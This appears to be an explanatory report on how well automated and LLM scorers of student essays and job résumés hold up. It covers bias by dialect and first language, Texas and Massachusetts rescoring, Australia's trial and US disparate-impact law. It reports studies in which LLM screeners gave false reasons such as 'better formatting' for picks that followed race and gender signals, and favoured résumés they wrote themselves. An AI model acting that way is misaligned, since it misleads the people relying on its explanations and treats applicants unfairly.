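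The direction of the error also depends on the scoring system. The Hechinger Report notes that an earlier system based on the language model BERT gave Asian Americans higher scores on reading questions than human scorers did. A school therefore can't assume that a new LLM has the same bias as the last one, or correct for it by adding a fixed number of points.

None of these studies grouped essays by dialect, and ethnicity is a poor substitute because many Black students write their school essays in standard English. If a scorer took a full point off the 5% of a group's essays that contained constructions like "he be working", the group's average would fall by only 0.05 points, and its SMD could easily stay within even ETS's strict limit.

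### Second-language writers

The largest recent study of first language and LLM scoring is *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*. Gayed fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open-weight model, on 480 essays and had it score a separate set of 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. The human scores were available only as low, medium or high, so Gayed sorted the model's scores into the same three bands.

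The model matched the human band at similar rates for essays by German speakers (76.5%) and Japanese speakers (79.1%), but its errors differed in direction. Among essays that humans rated high, the model also gave a high rating to 85.6% of those by German speakers but only 51.6% of those by Japanese speakers, and it rated all the rest medium. Among essays that humans rated low, it gave a medium rating to 51% of those by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish, compared with 34% of those by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. A college that placed students by the model's bands would hold back more East Asian writers with high human ratings and promote more European writers with low ones.

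The model's original scores, on a scale from 0 to 5, showed the same pattern. Within each band, speakers of the four European languages averaged 0.21 to 0.33 points more than speakers of the three East Asian ones. Gayed checked whether this gap came from the mix of first languages among the writers of the training essays and found no sign that it did. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of training essays, 56 and 52, but Korean speakers scored below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

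Gayed does not call this bias, because the bands are wide. The medium band covers scores of 2.5, 3 and 3.5. If German speakers in that band mostly deserved 3 or 3.5 and Japanese speakers mostly deserved 2.5 or 3, even a perfectly accurate scorer would produce a gap. This is plausible, since humans rated 61% of German speakers' essays high and 17% of Japanese speakers' essays.

More precise human scores would not entirely solve the problem. Suppose that the reliability of a human score, the share of its variance that reflects true differences, is $\rho$ in each group. In a simple model, the expected true score of someone in group $g$ with human score $H$ is

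$$E[T \mid H, g] = \rho H + (1-\rho)\mu_g,$$

where $\mu_g$ is the group's average. If $\rho = 0.7$ and two groups average 3 and 4, people with a human score of 3.5 have expected true scores of 3.35 and 3.65. An accurate machine would score the second group 0.3 points higher, and an analyst who matched students on the human score would accuse it of bias. That is why the fairness check needs an estimate of the true score.

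Still, the model's scores could depend on sentence structure or typical errors in ways the rubric doesn't justify, and both explanations could be partly right. Gayed cites a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored all four language groups tested more leniently than human raters did, and German speakers most leniently (SMD 0.29). Because two models favoured the same group, the pattern is less likely to be an accident of one model. But both studies used essays from the same collection, so both results could reflect the same real differences within the bands.

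A scorer's accuracy may also change as people learn. Barkaoui and Woodworth compared e-rater's scores with human ratings of particular writing features in 192 essays, written before and after a period of English study. The scores tended to be more strongly related to the ratings after the study period. A scorer could therefore be less informative about beginners even if it gave them the right score on average.

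### Essays with and without the writer's identity

Johnson and Zhang did not tell GPT-4o any student's ethnicity, and Gayed gave the model only the rubric, the topic and the essay. Only something in the writing could therefore have led these models to score the groups differently. An LLM might also score identical essays differently if it is told the student's name or that the student is learning English, but that is a separate fault that none of the studies above could detect.

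To test whether labels affect an LLM judge's scores, researchers could attach different names or notes at random to copies of the same essay, much as they do with job applications. Any consistent difference in scores would come from the label. To test the effect of the writing, they could leave the labels out and edit the essay's wording. Schools can remove names before scoring, but this doesn't address score differences caused by the wording.

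The two effects can also mix, because an LLM might infer who the writer is from the wording or from details in the essay, such as a mention of moving to the country the year before. Researchers could test for this by having the LLM score four versions of an essay, with and without the dialect and with and without the label. If the label lowers the score of the standard English version but not the dialect version, the LLM may already have inferred the writer's group from the dialect.

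Kelly-Riley (2024) found that human raters' criteria for "good writing" in a university portfolio assessment included the writer's perceived demographic characteristics. If raters also form such impressions from essays without names, removing the names would not remove the bias from the scores that an LLM learns to predict.

### Student groups in the Texas results

The Texas Education Agency compared its scoring engine with human raters in spring 2024 for seven overlapping groups of students: female, male, Black, Latino, white, economically disadvantaged, and emergent bilingual (still learning English). It used the random sample of about 917,000 responses that humans also scored.

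All eight essay questions and all eight one-point short-answer questions met the agency's criteria for every group. Among the eight two-point questions, one missed the exact-agreement criterion for male students and one missed it for emergent bilingual students. The average standardized mean differences were very small. The largest was 0.05, for female students on the two-point questions, where the engine scored slightly higher than the human raters.

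These results are reassuring about whether the engine departs from human raters more for some groups than for others. The agency's rule would have allowed larger differences, because it set the same limit for each group as for students overall, an SMD of up to 0.15 in either direction. The engine could have overscored one group by 0.15 and underscored another by 0.15, a difference of 0.30, and both would have passed. ETS's limit of 0.10 for groups on the GRE would have allowed a difference of at most 0.20.

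The agency did not report separate results for Asian students, Native American students or students with disabilities. About a tenth of the responses in the sample came from students outside the three ethnic groups it examined. The omission of Asian students matters because both e-rater and GPT-4o had scored the writing of some Asian groups differently than human raters did. The agency also treated emergent bilingual students as one group, so an advantage for speakers of one language could hide a disadvantage for speakers of another.

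The group results also do not cover the very short or copied essays that the engine automatically scored 0. Students still learning English may write less, and it would be useful to know whether, among essays that deserved some credit, theirs received these zeros more often than other students' essays.

### When human ratings are the only yardstick

All the criteria in the Texas comparison depend on human scores, so scorer X from the earlier example would pass them. The 2014 *Standards* require more than this. Madnani and Cahill (2018) point out in *Automated Scoring* that the *Standards* call for evidence that score interpretations are valid for relevant groups of test takers. They add that researchers in language technology seldom discuss bias in automated scores, partly because public essay collections often lack demographic data.

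A difference between human and machine scores doesn't show which is wrong. E-rater may have scored test takers in mainland China higher than human raters did because it failed to detect memorised text, or because the human raters were too harsh on non-native grammar. To judge between such explanations, ETS needed experts to reread the essays, and those experts were also human raters.

Score differences can also be checked against later grades. Wendler and Bridgeman summarise a study of how well the GRE as a whole predicted success in graduate school. Women got higher grades than their scores predicted, and African American and Asian American students got lower ones, but all the differences were very small. A similar comparison could show whether e-rater or a human rater better predicts each group's grades. But lecturers who mark coursework may have the same preferences as the essay raters,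 and applicants a university rejects never get grades there.

Researchers can avoid some of this circularity by editing essays, because they know what changed. If the state counts only the argument, and both the raters and the LLM take off half a point when the same argument appears in African American English, they agree perfectly and both are biased. Comparing scores on the two versions of the essay would identify this penalty, which no comparison between the LLM and those raters could detect. It would not show whether the group's average score is right, since students may also differ in what they have been taught about building an argument.

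## Errors, appeals and rescoring in public school tests

A school that doubts a student's score can ask for a person to reread the essay. Texas schools made more than 64,000 such requests in spring 2026, and a complaint from one Massachusetts school led to the discovery of about 1,400 wrong scores. These second readings are useful evidence about automated scoring on high-stakes tests, but they are easy to misinterpret because the essays are not a random sample.

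Most of the software involved is not an LLM. The Texas engine differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT because developers fit it to human scores for each question and it can only score. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that Texas officials give a different reason, which is that the engine does not "learn" from one response to the next. That doesn't set it apart, since an LLM's weights normally stay fixed while it scores too. The engines that Australia tried in 2013 predate today's LLMs. Massachusetts calls its scorer AI and bases its scores on essays that people have scored, which could describe either an older engine or a fine-tuned LLM.

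### What the Texas rescores can't settle

Texas schools asked the state to rescore written answers on its reading tests 2,758 times in spring 2024, 21,620 times in 2025 and 64,489 times in 2026. People do all the rescoring, and in 2026 they raised more than 13,300 scores. A computer had first assigned 58% of those scores, and people had assigned the other 42%.

Rachel White, an education professor at the University of Texas, thinks the increase in requests means that teachers increasingly disagree with the scores. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes it to superintendents telling each other that they can appeal. The success rate fits Matney's explanation better. Requests tripled in 2026 but the number of scores raised only doubled, so the share of requests that succeeded fell from about 30% to 21%. Part of that fall may be because the state had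 begun to rescore some of the most promising cases automatically.

The engine accounted for 58% of the raised scores, but the engine alone grades roughly three quarters of responses. If it made mistakes at the same rate as people, and schools appealed at random, it would account for about 75% of the raised scores. On this crude comparison, a score from a person was about twice as likely to be raised as a score from the engine.

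The comparison is unfair to human scorers, though, because the state sends them the hard cases. In spring 2024, people received more than half of the responses they scored because a model predicted that the engine would probably get them wrong. To see how much this matters, suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 essays are hard, and that people and the engine are equally accurate, each scoring 9% of hard essays and 3% of easy ones too low. People receive 1,000 essays at random and another 1,500 that the system recognised as hard.

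| First scorer | Easy essays | Hard essays | Scores that are too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 7,200 | 300 | 216 + 27 = 243 |
| People | 800 | 1,700 | 24 + 153 = 177 |

If schools appeal every score that is too low, the engine accounts for 243 of the 420 raised scores, or 58%. So the Texas split could arise even if the engine and people were equally accurate on every kind of essay. If the engine made twice as many mistakes on hard essays, its share would rise only to 60%, because it keeps few of them.

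Schools also choose which tests to submit for rescoring. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), a summary of Menchaca's article, mentions a district that submitted tests from students who were two points short of the next performance level. The North East district reviewed its scores and requested no rescoring because it decided that requests would not help its scores or ratings. Both districts were considering what a higher score would gain them, which is different from how likely the first score was to be wrong.

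Texas never lowers a score on review, and this produces gains even when neither scorer is biased. Let a student's true score be $T$, the first score $T + e_1$ and the second $T + e_2$, where the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The student keeps the higher score, so the average gain from an appeal is

$$E[\max(e_1, e_2)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\,\sigma.$$

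If the typical error is one point, an appeal is worth more than half a point on average. In the state's random sample from 2024, two people reading the same essay gave it different marks for ideas 31 to 40% of the time, depending on the question, and the second reader's mark was as likely to be higher as lower. The second reader would therefore have given about 16 to 20% of randomly chosen essays a higher mark for ideas. The reported score combines two readings, so this is only a rough guide, but it makes a 21% success rate for appeals look unremarkable.

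A Texas court considered the rescores in July 2025, when it ruled against a group of districts that had sued over the test. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring shows whether the engine's score matched a person's, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". This is true, but the state treats the human score as the right one, since it replaces the engine's score with the human score whenever a person reads the response.

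One result from Dallas is much harder to explain as ordinary disagreement. According to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), reprinted from *The Dallas Morning News*, Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% received higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that schools submitted, compared with 28% of all submissions at the time.

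The scoring rules may account for the size of those jumps. Under the rules that the Texas Education Agency describes for 2024, an essay that gets 0 for ideas also gets 0 for conventions, and the final score is the sum of two readings. If a new scorer raises the ideas mark from 0 to 1, the essay gains two points for ideas and up to four for conventions. But the rules don't explain why the third grade stood out. An agency official told the superintendent of another district, Alpine, that such discrepancies reflect the "inherent variability in evaluating writing" and affect both human and machine scores. But general variability should affect every grade, not the third in particular.

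The agency could test whether the engine is worse than people by using its random sample, in which each essay has an engine score and an independent human score. Experts could rescore some of these essays without seeing either score, and their scores could be higher or lower than the originals. The agency could then count how often the engine and the original raters put a student on the wrong side of a pass mark. This would work provided the experts are more accurate than both. To compare the success rates of appeals against engine scores and human scores, the agency would also need to say how many of the 64,489 requests concerned engine scores.

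### The spike in zeros

Complaints began with the engine's first use, in December 2023, when zeros on written answers increased across Texas. The state gave two explanations, The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024. It said that most students who take the test in December are retaking it after a low score, and that under a redesign of the test, an answer could get 0 for lacking any coherent structure or evidence, not only for being blank, as in December 2022.

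Retaking explains why December scores are lower than spring scores, but the new rules are a more plausible explanation for the difference between the two Decembers, since many students were presumably retaking the test in December 2022 too. The new rules could also explain the zeros in Lewisville, where the superintendent reported a "drastic increase" even though the district's students on an altered schedule take the test for the first time in December. But the engine and the new rules were both introduced between the two Decembers, so it's impossible to tell from the number of zeros how much each contributed.

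Scoring the same essays both ways would have separated them. Instead, the Texas Education Agency's *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024) explains that districts could make an appointment to view essays that scored 0, but could not discuss the scoring or request a rescore there. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, guidance from a regional service centre for schools, cites these viewings to support its claim that the zeros were correct and that students had written off topic or not answered the question. Some surely had, but viewing an essay without rescoring it does not independently check the score.

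Better evidence comes from spring 2024. On seven of the eight essay questions, the engine's average mark for ideas was slightly higher than the human average on the same randomly chosen essays, so harsh scoring by the engine is unlikely to explain low marks in general. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests, testified in the districts' lawsuit that the evidence pointed to a real decline in achievement. But the spring comparison leaves out the very short and copied essays that the engine automatically scored 0, and it can't rule out a fault on a particular question in another year.

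### Savings, fees and school ratings

The agency estimates that scoring every essay by hand would cost Texas an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. In May 2026 The Austin Chronicle reported a lower figure from the agency, a net saving of about $9.8 million between 2023 and 2024. Accounts of the number of scorers before the change also differ, with one giving about 15,000 and the other about 6,000, but both imply a cut of roughly two thirds.

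The savings affect what the test can measure. The redesigned test has six to seven times as many written questions as the old one, and officials said they wanted to keep as many of them as they could. If the alternative to machine scoring is multiple choice, some loss of accuracy on each essay might be acceptable for a test that includes more writing.

Appeals pass part of the cost of checking to schools. A request is free if the score rises and costs $50 if it doesn't. If every unsuccessful request in 2026 incurred the fee, districts paid about

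$$(64{,}489 - 13{,}300) \times \$50 \approx \$2.6 \text{ million},$$

or $192 for each score that went up. Families can also ask, but Ben Jones, the principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, doubts that parents at his school would risk $50, since most of its students come from low-income families. He is grateful that the district takes the risk for them. More than 250 districts and charter networks sent requests in 2026, out of about 1,200 in the state. Elsewhere, a student with an equally wrong score had to rely on a parent or on the state.

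Uneven use of appeals also affects comparisons between schools. Suppose two schools each have 400 pupils, and their essays are equally good overall. One school requests rescoring for 60 pupils who narrowly failed, and 20 of them then pass, which raises its pass rate by five percentage points. The other school requests none. The resulting gap comes from how the schools used appeals, so it is construct-irrelevant variance if the state interprets it as a difference in teaching.

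Test results largely determine the A-to-F grades that Texas gives its schools, so a few points can matter a great deal. If a school gets five failing grades in a row, the education commissioner must close it or replace the district's elected board with an appointed one. Dallas estimated that rescoring in 2026 helped four schools rise from C to B and one from D to C. In Arlington, 38 schools got higher scores in December 2025 after the district sent tests back, and some of them rose from F to D. According to ESC Region 13's *STAAR and AI*, a higher score counts towards the school's rating only if the request arrives within the rescoring window. A later request can change only the student's result.

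Alpine's superintendent, Michelle Rinehart, objects that the rating system makes no allowance for error in the scores. If ordinary scoring error could move a school from a D to an F, the state could have people score more of the school's essays before imposing a penalty, even if the district couldn't pay for appeals.

Texas has dealt with part of the problem for individual students. Since December 2025, the state has automatically rescored the essay of any student within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, January bulletin, 2026). The law will require this, at no cost to schools, from the 2027–28 school year, when a new test replaces the current one (Texas Education Agency, *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026).

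Automatic rescoring no longer depends on whether a district can pay. But a student one point below the passing score gets a second reading and a student just above it doesn't, though both scores may be equally unreliable. If scores can only rise, the rule will reduce undeserved fails and add some undeserved passes. That is reasonable if wrongly failing a student does much more harm than wrongly passing one, as in the diploma example. The rule still misses large errors, since a student three points short of passing gets no second reading even if the essay deserved four more points.

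Texas also corrected scores in 2026 without waiting for appeals. The Texas Tribune reported in September that about 27,200 students received extra credit for short typed answers, such as a word or a number. The scoring engine had not graded these answers. Content experts had reviewed those that did not fit the original rules and could decide to accept, for example, "ferst" for "first". About 1.7% of the 1.6 million exams in the review gained points, and nine schools and five districts got higher ratings.

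This correction reached about twice as many students as that spring's successful appeals. A faulty rule for scoring short answers is easier to repair than an error in essay scoring because, once someone finds it, the state can search for every student who gave the same answer, while essays have no exact duplicates. The correction also shows that scoring faults can change school ratings even without an LLM or an essay-scoring engine.

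### How a teacher found the Massachusetts error

In 2025 a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some students' scores did not match their essays. A district official reviewed three of the essays. Two scores seemed to be off by one or two points, but she judged that an essay scored 0 out of 7 deserved a 6. The state's contractor, Cognia, then found that a technical fault had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. The state said this averaged one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

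The error rate was about one essay in 536. A random audit of 1,000 essays would have included 1.9 faulty ones on average, and the probability that it would have included none is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1{,}400}{750{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.15.$$

About 15% of such audits would miss the fault because they would include no wrong scores. Many others would include only one or two, which an analyst could easily dismiss as ordinary disagreement. A state new to automated scoring, as New Jersey was in 2026, could find a clean audit of this size more reassuring than it should.

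Massachusetts ran a much larger check, in which people also scored 10% of the essays, or about 75,000. If the state chose these at random from all the essays, about 140 of them should have had faulty scores. The published explanation does not cover why a teacher found the fault first, but 140 bad scores could be hard to notice among the usual disagreements between people and the software. Suppose the two normally differ by two points or more on 5% of essays, which would be 3,750 of the 75,000. The fault would add at most 140 more, raising the share to at most 5.2%.

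The teacher had an advantage over the audit because they knew the students' writing and would be surprised by a 0 for a good writer. An audit could use similar information by comparing each essay score with the student's answers to other questions and sending the most surprising scores to a person. It could also check results by batch or hour, since a temporary fault may affect many essays scored at about the same time.

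### Australia's trial of machine marking

Australia decided against machine marking for NAPLAN, its national assessment of literacy and numeracy, despite favourable evidence from a trial. The test's administrator, ACARA, engaged four companies to score persuasive essays and later published their results in *An Evaluation of Automated Scoring of NAPLAN Persuasive Writing* (2015).

One of the four, Measurement Incorporated, used a descendant of Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade. It trained its software on 677 essays with human scores, checked it on another 340, and then scored 339 essays without seeing the human scores. In its 2013 report, the company concluded that the software's scores were equivalent to human readers' scores on all ten of NAPLAN's criteria, which include ideas, text structure and the use of persuasive devices. It also reported that Utah had used the engine since 2009 as the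 sole scorer of a statewide writing test, scoring 344,000 responses.

A sample of 339 essays is reasonable for estimating average agreement but too small to test for rare failures. A fault as common as the one in Massachusetts would have had about a 53% chance of appearing in none of the 339 essays. The trial also compared the company's own product with human scores, and the students' essays all answered a single persuasive-writing question.

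NAPLAN defines the "audience" criterion as the ability to orient, engage and persuade a reader. According to the company, its software assessed this partly by the length of paragraphs and of the whole response, and by how specific the words were. Its models also contained patterns too complex for anyone to inspect, which the company regarded as a strength because the software could find features that its designers hadn't thought of. That may well improve agreement, but teachers can't check whether a pattern has anything to do with persuasion.

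In a 2017 report for the New South Wales Teachers Federation, Les Perelman, one of BABEL's creators, argued against the plan to use automated marking for Australia's writing test. He raised much the same objections as he had to e-rater. Australia's education ministers decided against the plan, and their decision became public in January 2018.

The decision isn't evidence that the engines scored badly. Perelman's objections were largely about how students and teachers would respond to machine marking, which essays from a trial could not show. ACARA could have investigated this by telling some students in advance how the software worked, then comparing their essays and the teaching they received with those of students who expected human markers. Utah and Australia may also have disagreed about how much risk to writing lessons was acceptable, a policy question that can't be settled by measuring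 how closely machine and human scores agree.

### Appeals as validity evidence

Appeals are good at revealing that a serious fault exists. Suppose that each of the 1,400 students in Massachusetts had only a 1% chance that someone would notice the wrong score and complain. The probability that nobody would complain is $0.99^{1400}$, or less than one in a million. But on average, only 14 students would get a correction through a complaint about their own score. The other 1,386 would get one only if officials treated a complaint as a sign of a wider fault and looked for other wrong scores, as they did in Massachusetts.

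Appeals are much worse at revealing scores that are too high than scores that are too low. A student who gets an undeserved 6 has no reason to complain, and neither does a school whose rating depends on it. The LLM judge in Zhu's experiment nearly always erred by being too lenient, so it would attract few appeals. If a state's scoring engine became more lenient after an update, complaints might fall, and officials could mistake this for an improvement in accuracy.

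If the rescorer shares the engine's bias against a dialect, an appeal can fail even though the original score was wrong, and the district still pays $50.

Successful appeals can provide some evidence about consequences, which agreement studies usually lack. Dallas submitted tests from 59 students at Thomas Jefferson High for rescoring, and 22 came back with higher scores. Seven students moved from failing the English test to passing it. Some no longer had to take remedial English, one could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team, and another could fit an advanced course into her schedule. If the new scores are right, scoring errors would have denied these students opportunities.

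The new scores can't show whether remedial English helps the students who are still in it. Automatic rescoring could help answer this, because among students who first scored one point short of passing, it moves some up and leaves others in the remedial class. Comparing the two groups' later grades would be informative, though the students who moved up may also be better writers. If the students who stayed in the remedial class learned less than similar students who left it, the state would have a reason to change what it does with low scores, even when a second reading confirms them.

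## Scoring job applicants

A score on a job application is mostly a prediction about work that nobody has done yet, whereas an essay score is a rating of existing work, which trained readers can check by reading the same essay. If an LLM gives a nurse's résumé 8 out of 10 and three recruiters agree, the recruiters have only made the same prediction, and all four could be wrong about how well the nurse will do the job. Recruiters also rarely learn how the people they turned down would have done, so they get little chance to correct their judgement.

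### Checking a prediction against later work

Psychologists who study hiring use criterion validation, which means correlating applicants' scores with a later measure of job performance (the criterion), such as supervisors' ratings or sales. But rejected applicants have no job performance to measure.

Suppose an employer hires only the top-scoring fifth of applicants. Their scores are much less spread out than everyone's, which lowers the correlation. If the correlation among all applicants would be $r$, and $u$ is the standard deviation of scores among the people hired divided by the standard deviation among all applicants, the employer will see a correlation of

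$$r_{\text{hired}} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

For the top fifth of normally distributed scores, $u$ is about 0.47, so a true correlation of 0.5 shows up as only 0.26. An analyst can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, but must assume that scores relate to performance in the same way among applicants who weren't hired. If the LLM gives low scores to everyone with a career break, the employer has no data on whether these people would have done well. The size of the correction is also disputed. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had corrected too much, and lowered the estimated correlation between tests of general cognitive ability and job performance from 0.51 to 0.31.

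An employer could avoid part of the problem by storing the LLM's scores for a year without looking at them, hiring as before, and then comparing the scores with performance. A quicker method is to score the résumés of current staff, but staff may differ from applicants, and the weakest may already have left. Either way, the performance measure can be faulty. If supervisors underrate older workers and the LLM underrates older applicants, the correlation will overstate how well the LLM predicts performance.

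Content validation doesn't require data on outcomes. Someone does a job analysis, listing the important tasks and the skills they require, and the employer then shows that the test represents them. A dosage calculation is a sample of what nurses do, and an LLM could score the written working much as it scores an essay. A résumé is the applicant's account of past jobs and training, so it isn't a sample of nursing. The employer can still use a job analysis to decide which qualifications to look for, but someone then has to check that the LLM finds them and ignores everything else.

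### Résumé pairs with a known right answer

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested LLM résumé screening without recruiters' ratings or performance data. They collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories from Greenhouse, a recruiting platform. LLMs sorted each description into required and preferred qualifications and wrote a résumé that met exactly the required ones. A weaker version removed one, two or three required qualifications, and a stronger version added the same number of preferred ones. In each pair, one candidate has every qualification the other has and at least one more, so the right choice doesn't depend on how an employer weighs a degree against experience.

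For other pairs, the LLMs reworded a résumé without changing the qualifications, and the researchers gave the two copies different signals of race and gender. Some signals were names, and others were explicit, such as an award from a professional association for a particular group. The right answer for these pairs is to decline to choose. The two kinds of pair serve the same purpose as the two kinds of edit Chen and colleagues made to scientific claims.

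The researchers reviewed 80 pairs by hand, removed four with minor errors, and discarded pairs that differed only trivially. Nine models then compared the candidates. In the table below, each range covers résumés written by Claude and by Gemini. The last column is 100% minus the models' correct choices and refusals.

| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Chose the better candidate, three apart | Chose the weaker candidate, software jobs |
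|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 2% |

When two candidates differed by a single qualification, as applicants for a competitive job probably often do, even the best model failed to pick the better one in about one pair in ten. But for the median model, 93% of the errors were refusals to choose. Of the two Llama models, the smaller chose the better candidate for software jobs 74% of the time and the larger 72%, but the smaller picked the weaker candidate seven times as often. The larger model therefore does much less harm if a recruiter reads every undecided pair.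 But if the software advances only the candidates a model picks, a refusal is as bad for the better candidate as a wrong choice.

Castleman and colleagues also tested the models on anonymised real résumés from Reddit, where the share of correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average. All nine models are behind the leading ones of late 2026, and newer and larger models did better, so current screeners may well improve on these results.

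The paper calls the share of correct choices "criterion validity", although the job description, rather than anyone's job performance, determines which choices are correct. If a hospital's advertisement prefers a master's degree that makes no difference to the work, a model gets credit for preferring it too. The researchers accept that good results are necessary but not sufficient for validity. An employer whose screener chose correctly 99% of the time would still need a job analysis to show that the advertised requirements are relevant to the work.

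### Race, gender and names

When the résumés of equally qualified candidates carried demographic signals, most models picked one candidate over the other more than 10% of the time. Some gave false reasons, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. With explicit signals, models picked a white man over an equally qualified candidate in 14% of cases, compared with an average of 24% for Black men, Black women and white women. When Castleman and colleagues required a choice, the models again tended to pick white men least often. GPT-5 was close to even, and the differences shrank or reversed for a sales job that required German. When one candidate was better qualified, errors favoured the four groups at similar rates.

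Wilson and Caliskan had found nearly the opposite in a 2024 study of résumé screening. Their models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in only 11%. They tested embedding models, which rank résumés by how closely their text matches a job description, whereas Castleman and colleagues used chat models that compare two candidates. Castleman and colleagues suggest that training chat models to avoid bias may have overcorrected them. That is plausible, but they did not compare the same model before and after that training, and some of their signals were much more conspicuous than a name.

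As with essay scorers, an employer can't predict from published research which group its screener will favour. Hiding names is sensible and easy, but awards, clubs and colleges can still hint at an applicant's group.

### When the scorer wrote the résumé

LLMs can also favour their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that LLM evaluators preferred résumés they had generated over equivalent ones written by people or other models. In simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same LLM as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. If 20 of every 100 applicants with human-written résumés were shortlisted, about 25 to 32 of every 100 who used the employer's LLM would be.

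LLMs' preference for their own text is construct-irrelevant variance for almost any job, since using the same model as the employer doesn't make an applicant better at the work. It also gives applicants a reason to find out which model an employer uses. Simple measures to stop the LLMs from recognising their own text reduced the preference by more than half.

Castleman and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini did not necessarily judge better when comparing résumés they had written themselves. This finding is compatible with models preferring their own style. The same model wrote both résumés in each pair, so such a preference would not have helped either candidate.

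### What a selection ratio measures

Employers check a screener's selection rates more often than its predictions. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb from 1978, federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Like the raw score gap between groups of students, this ratio compares only outcomes.

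Suppose 200 white and 100 Black people apply for a job, and an LLM scores their résumés out of 10. The employer interviews everyone who scores at least 7, which is 60 of the white applicants (30%) and 21 of the Black applicants (21%). The ratio is

$$\frac{0.21}{0.30} = 0.70,$$

so the screener fails the test. The employer then lowers the cut score to 6 and interviews 100 white applicants (50%) and 42 Black applicants (42%). The ratio is now 0.84, and the screener passes.

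More Black applicants get an interview, which may be an improvement. But the scores haven't changed, so if they didn't predict performance before, they still don't. A lottery would give each group the same expected interview rate without predicting performance at all.

Equal selection rates can conceal unequal accuracy. In a hypothetical pool of 100 men and 100 women, 40 in each group would do the job well. A screener selects 30 from each group, for a perfect ratio of 1. The 30 men include 27 who are capable. Among the women the screener does no better than chance, so only about 12 of the 30 are capable. An audit of the ratio would not detect that the employer turned away 13 capable men and about 28 capable women.

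The ratio also depends on how much of the hiring process it covers. If a résumé screener and the interview that follows each have a ratio of 0.85, both pass, but the overall ratio is $0.85^2 \approx 0.72$, which fails. A vendor could therefore report its screener's ratio accurately while the employer's overall process still has an adverse impact.

A low ratio doesn't prove that a score is invalid, and neither does a score gap between groups of students. US law has long dealt with this by requiring evidence from the employer.

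### US law since 2025

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral rule excludes one group more than another. Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test, neither of which was significantly related to doing the job well.

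A disparate-impact case now has three steps. Applicants must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact. Bad effects alone therefore don't make a test unlawful, but they oblige the employer to defend the test's validity. This is fairly close to Messick's rule for tracing effects to their cause.

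The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, describe how to supply that defence through criterion, content or construct validation and are the source of the four-fifths rule. Since 2025 the federal government has been trying to dismantle this system. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had by then deleted its guidance on adverse impact from AI selection tools. The EEOC later stopped investigations based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

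On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's approach is unconstitutional because it pressures employers to make decisions by race. The Office cites New Haven's fire department, which discarded a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it. In the Office's view, selection procedures should be presumed job-related, and an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. The Office also calls the validation rules in the Guidelines unlawful, and objects that they list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion study and 19 for a content study.

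The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still lose disparate-impact cases, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains. An attorney quoted by SHRM, a human resources association, noted that private plaintiffs can still sue and that the Guidelines had not been rescinded. The EEOC has announced plans to rescind them (National Law Review, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*, 2026), and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. No final rule appears to have followed by early December. The federal government's own personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective July 31, but agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed procedures, according to the law firm NT Lakis.

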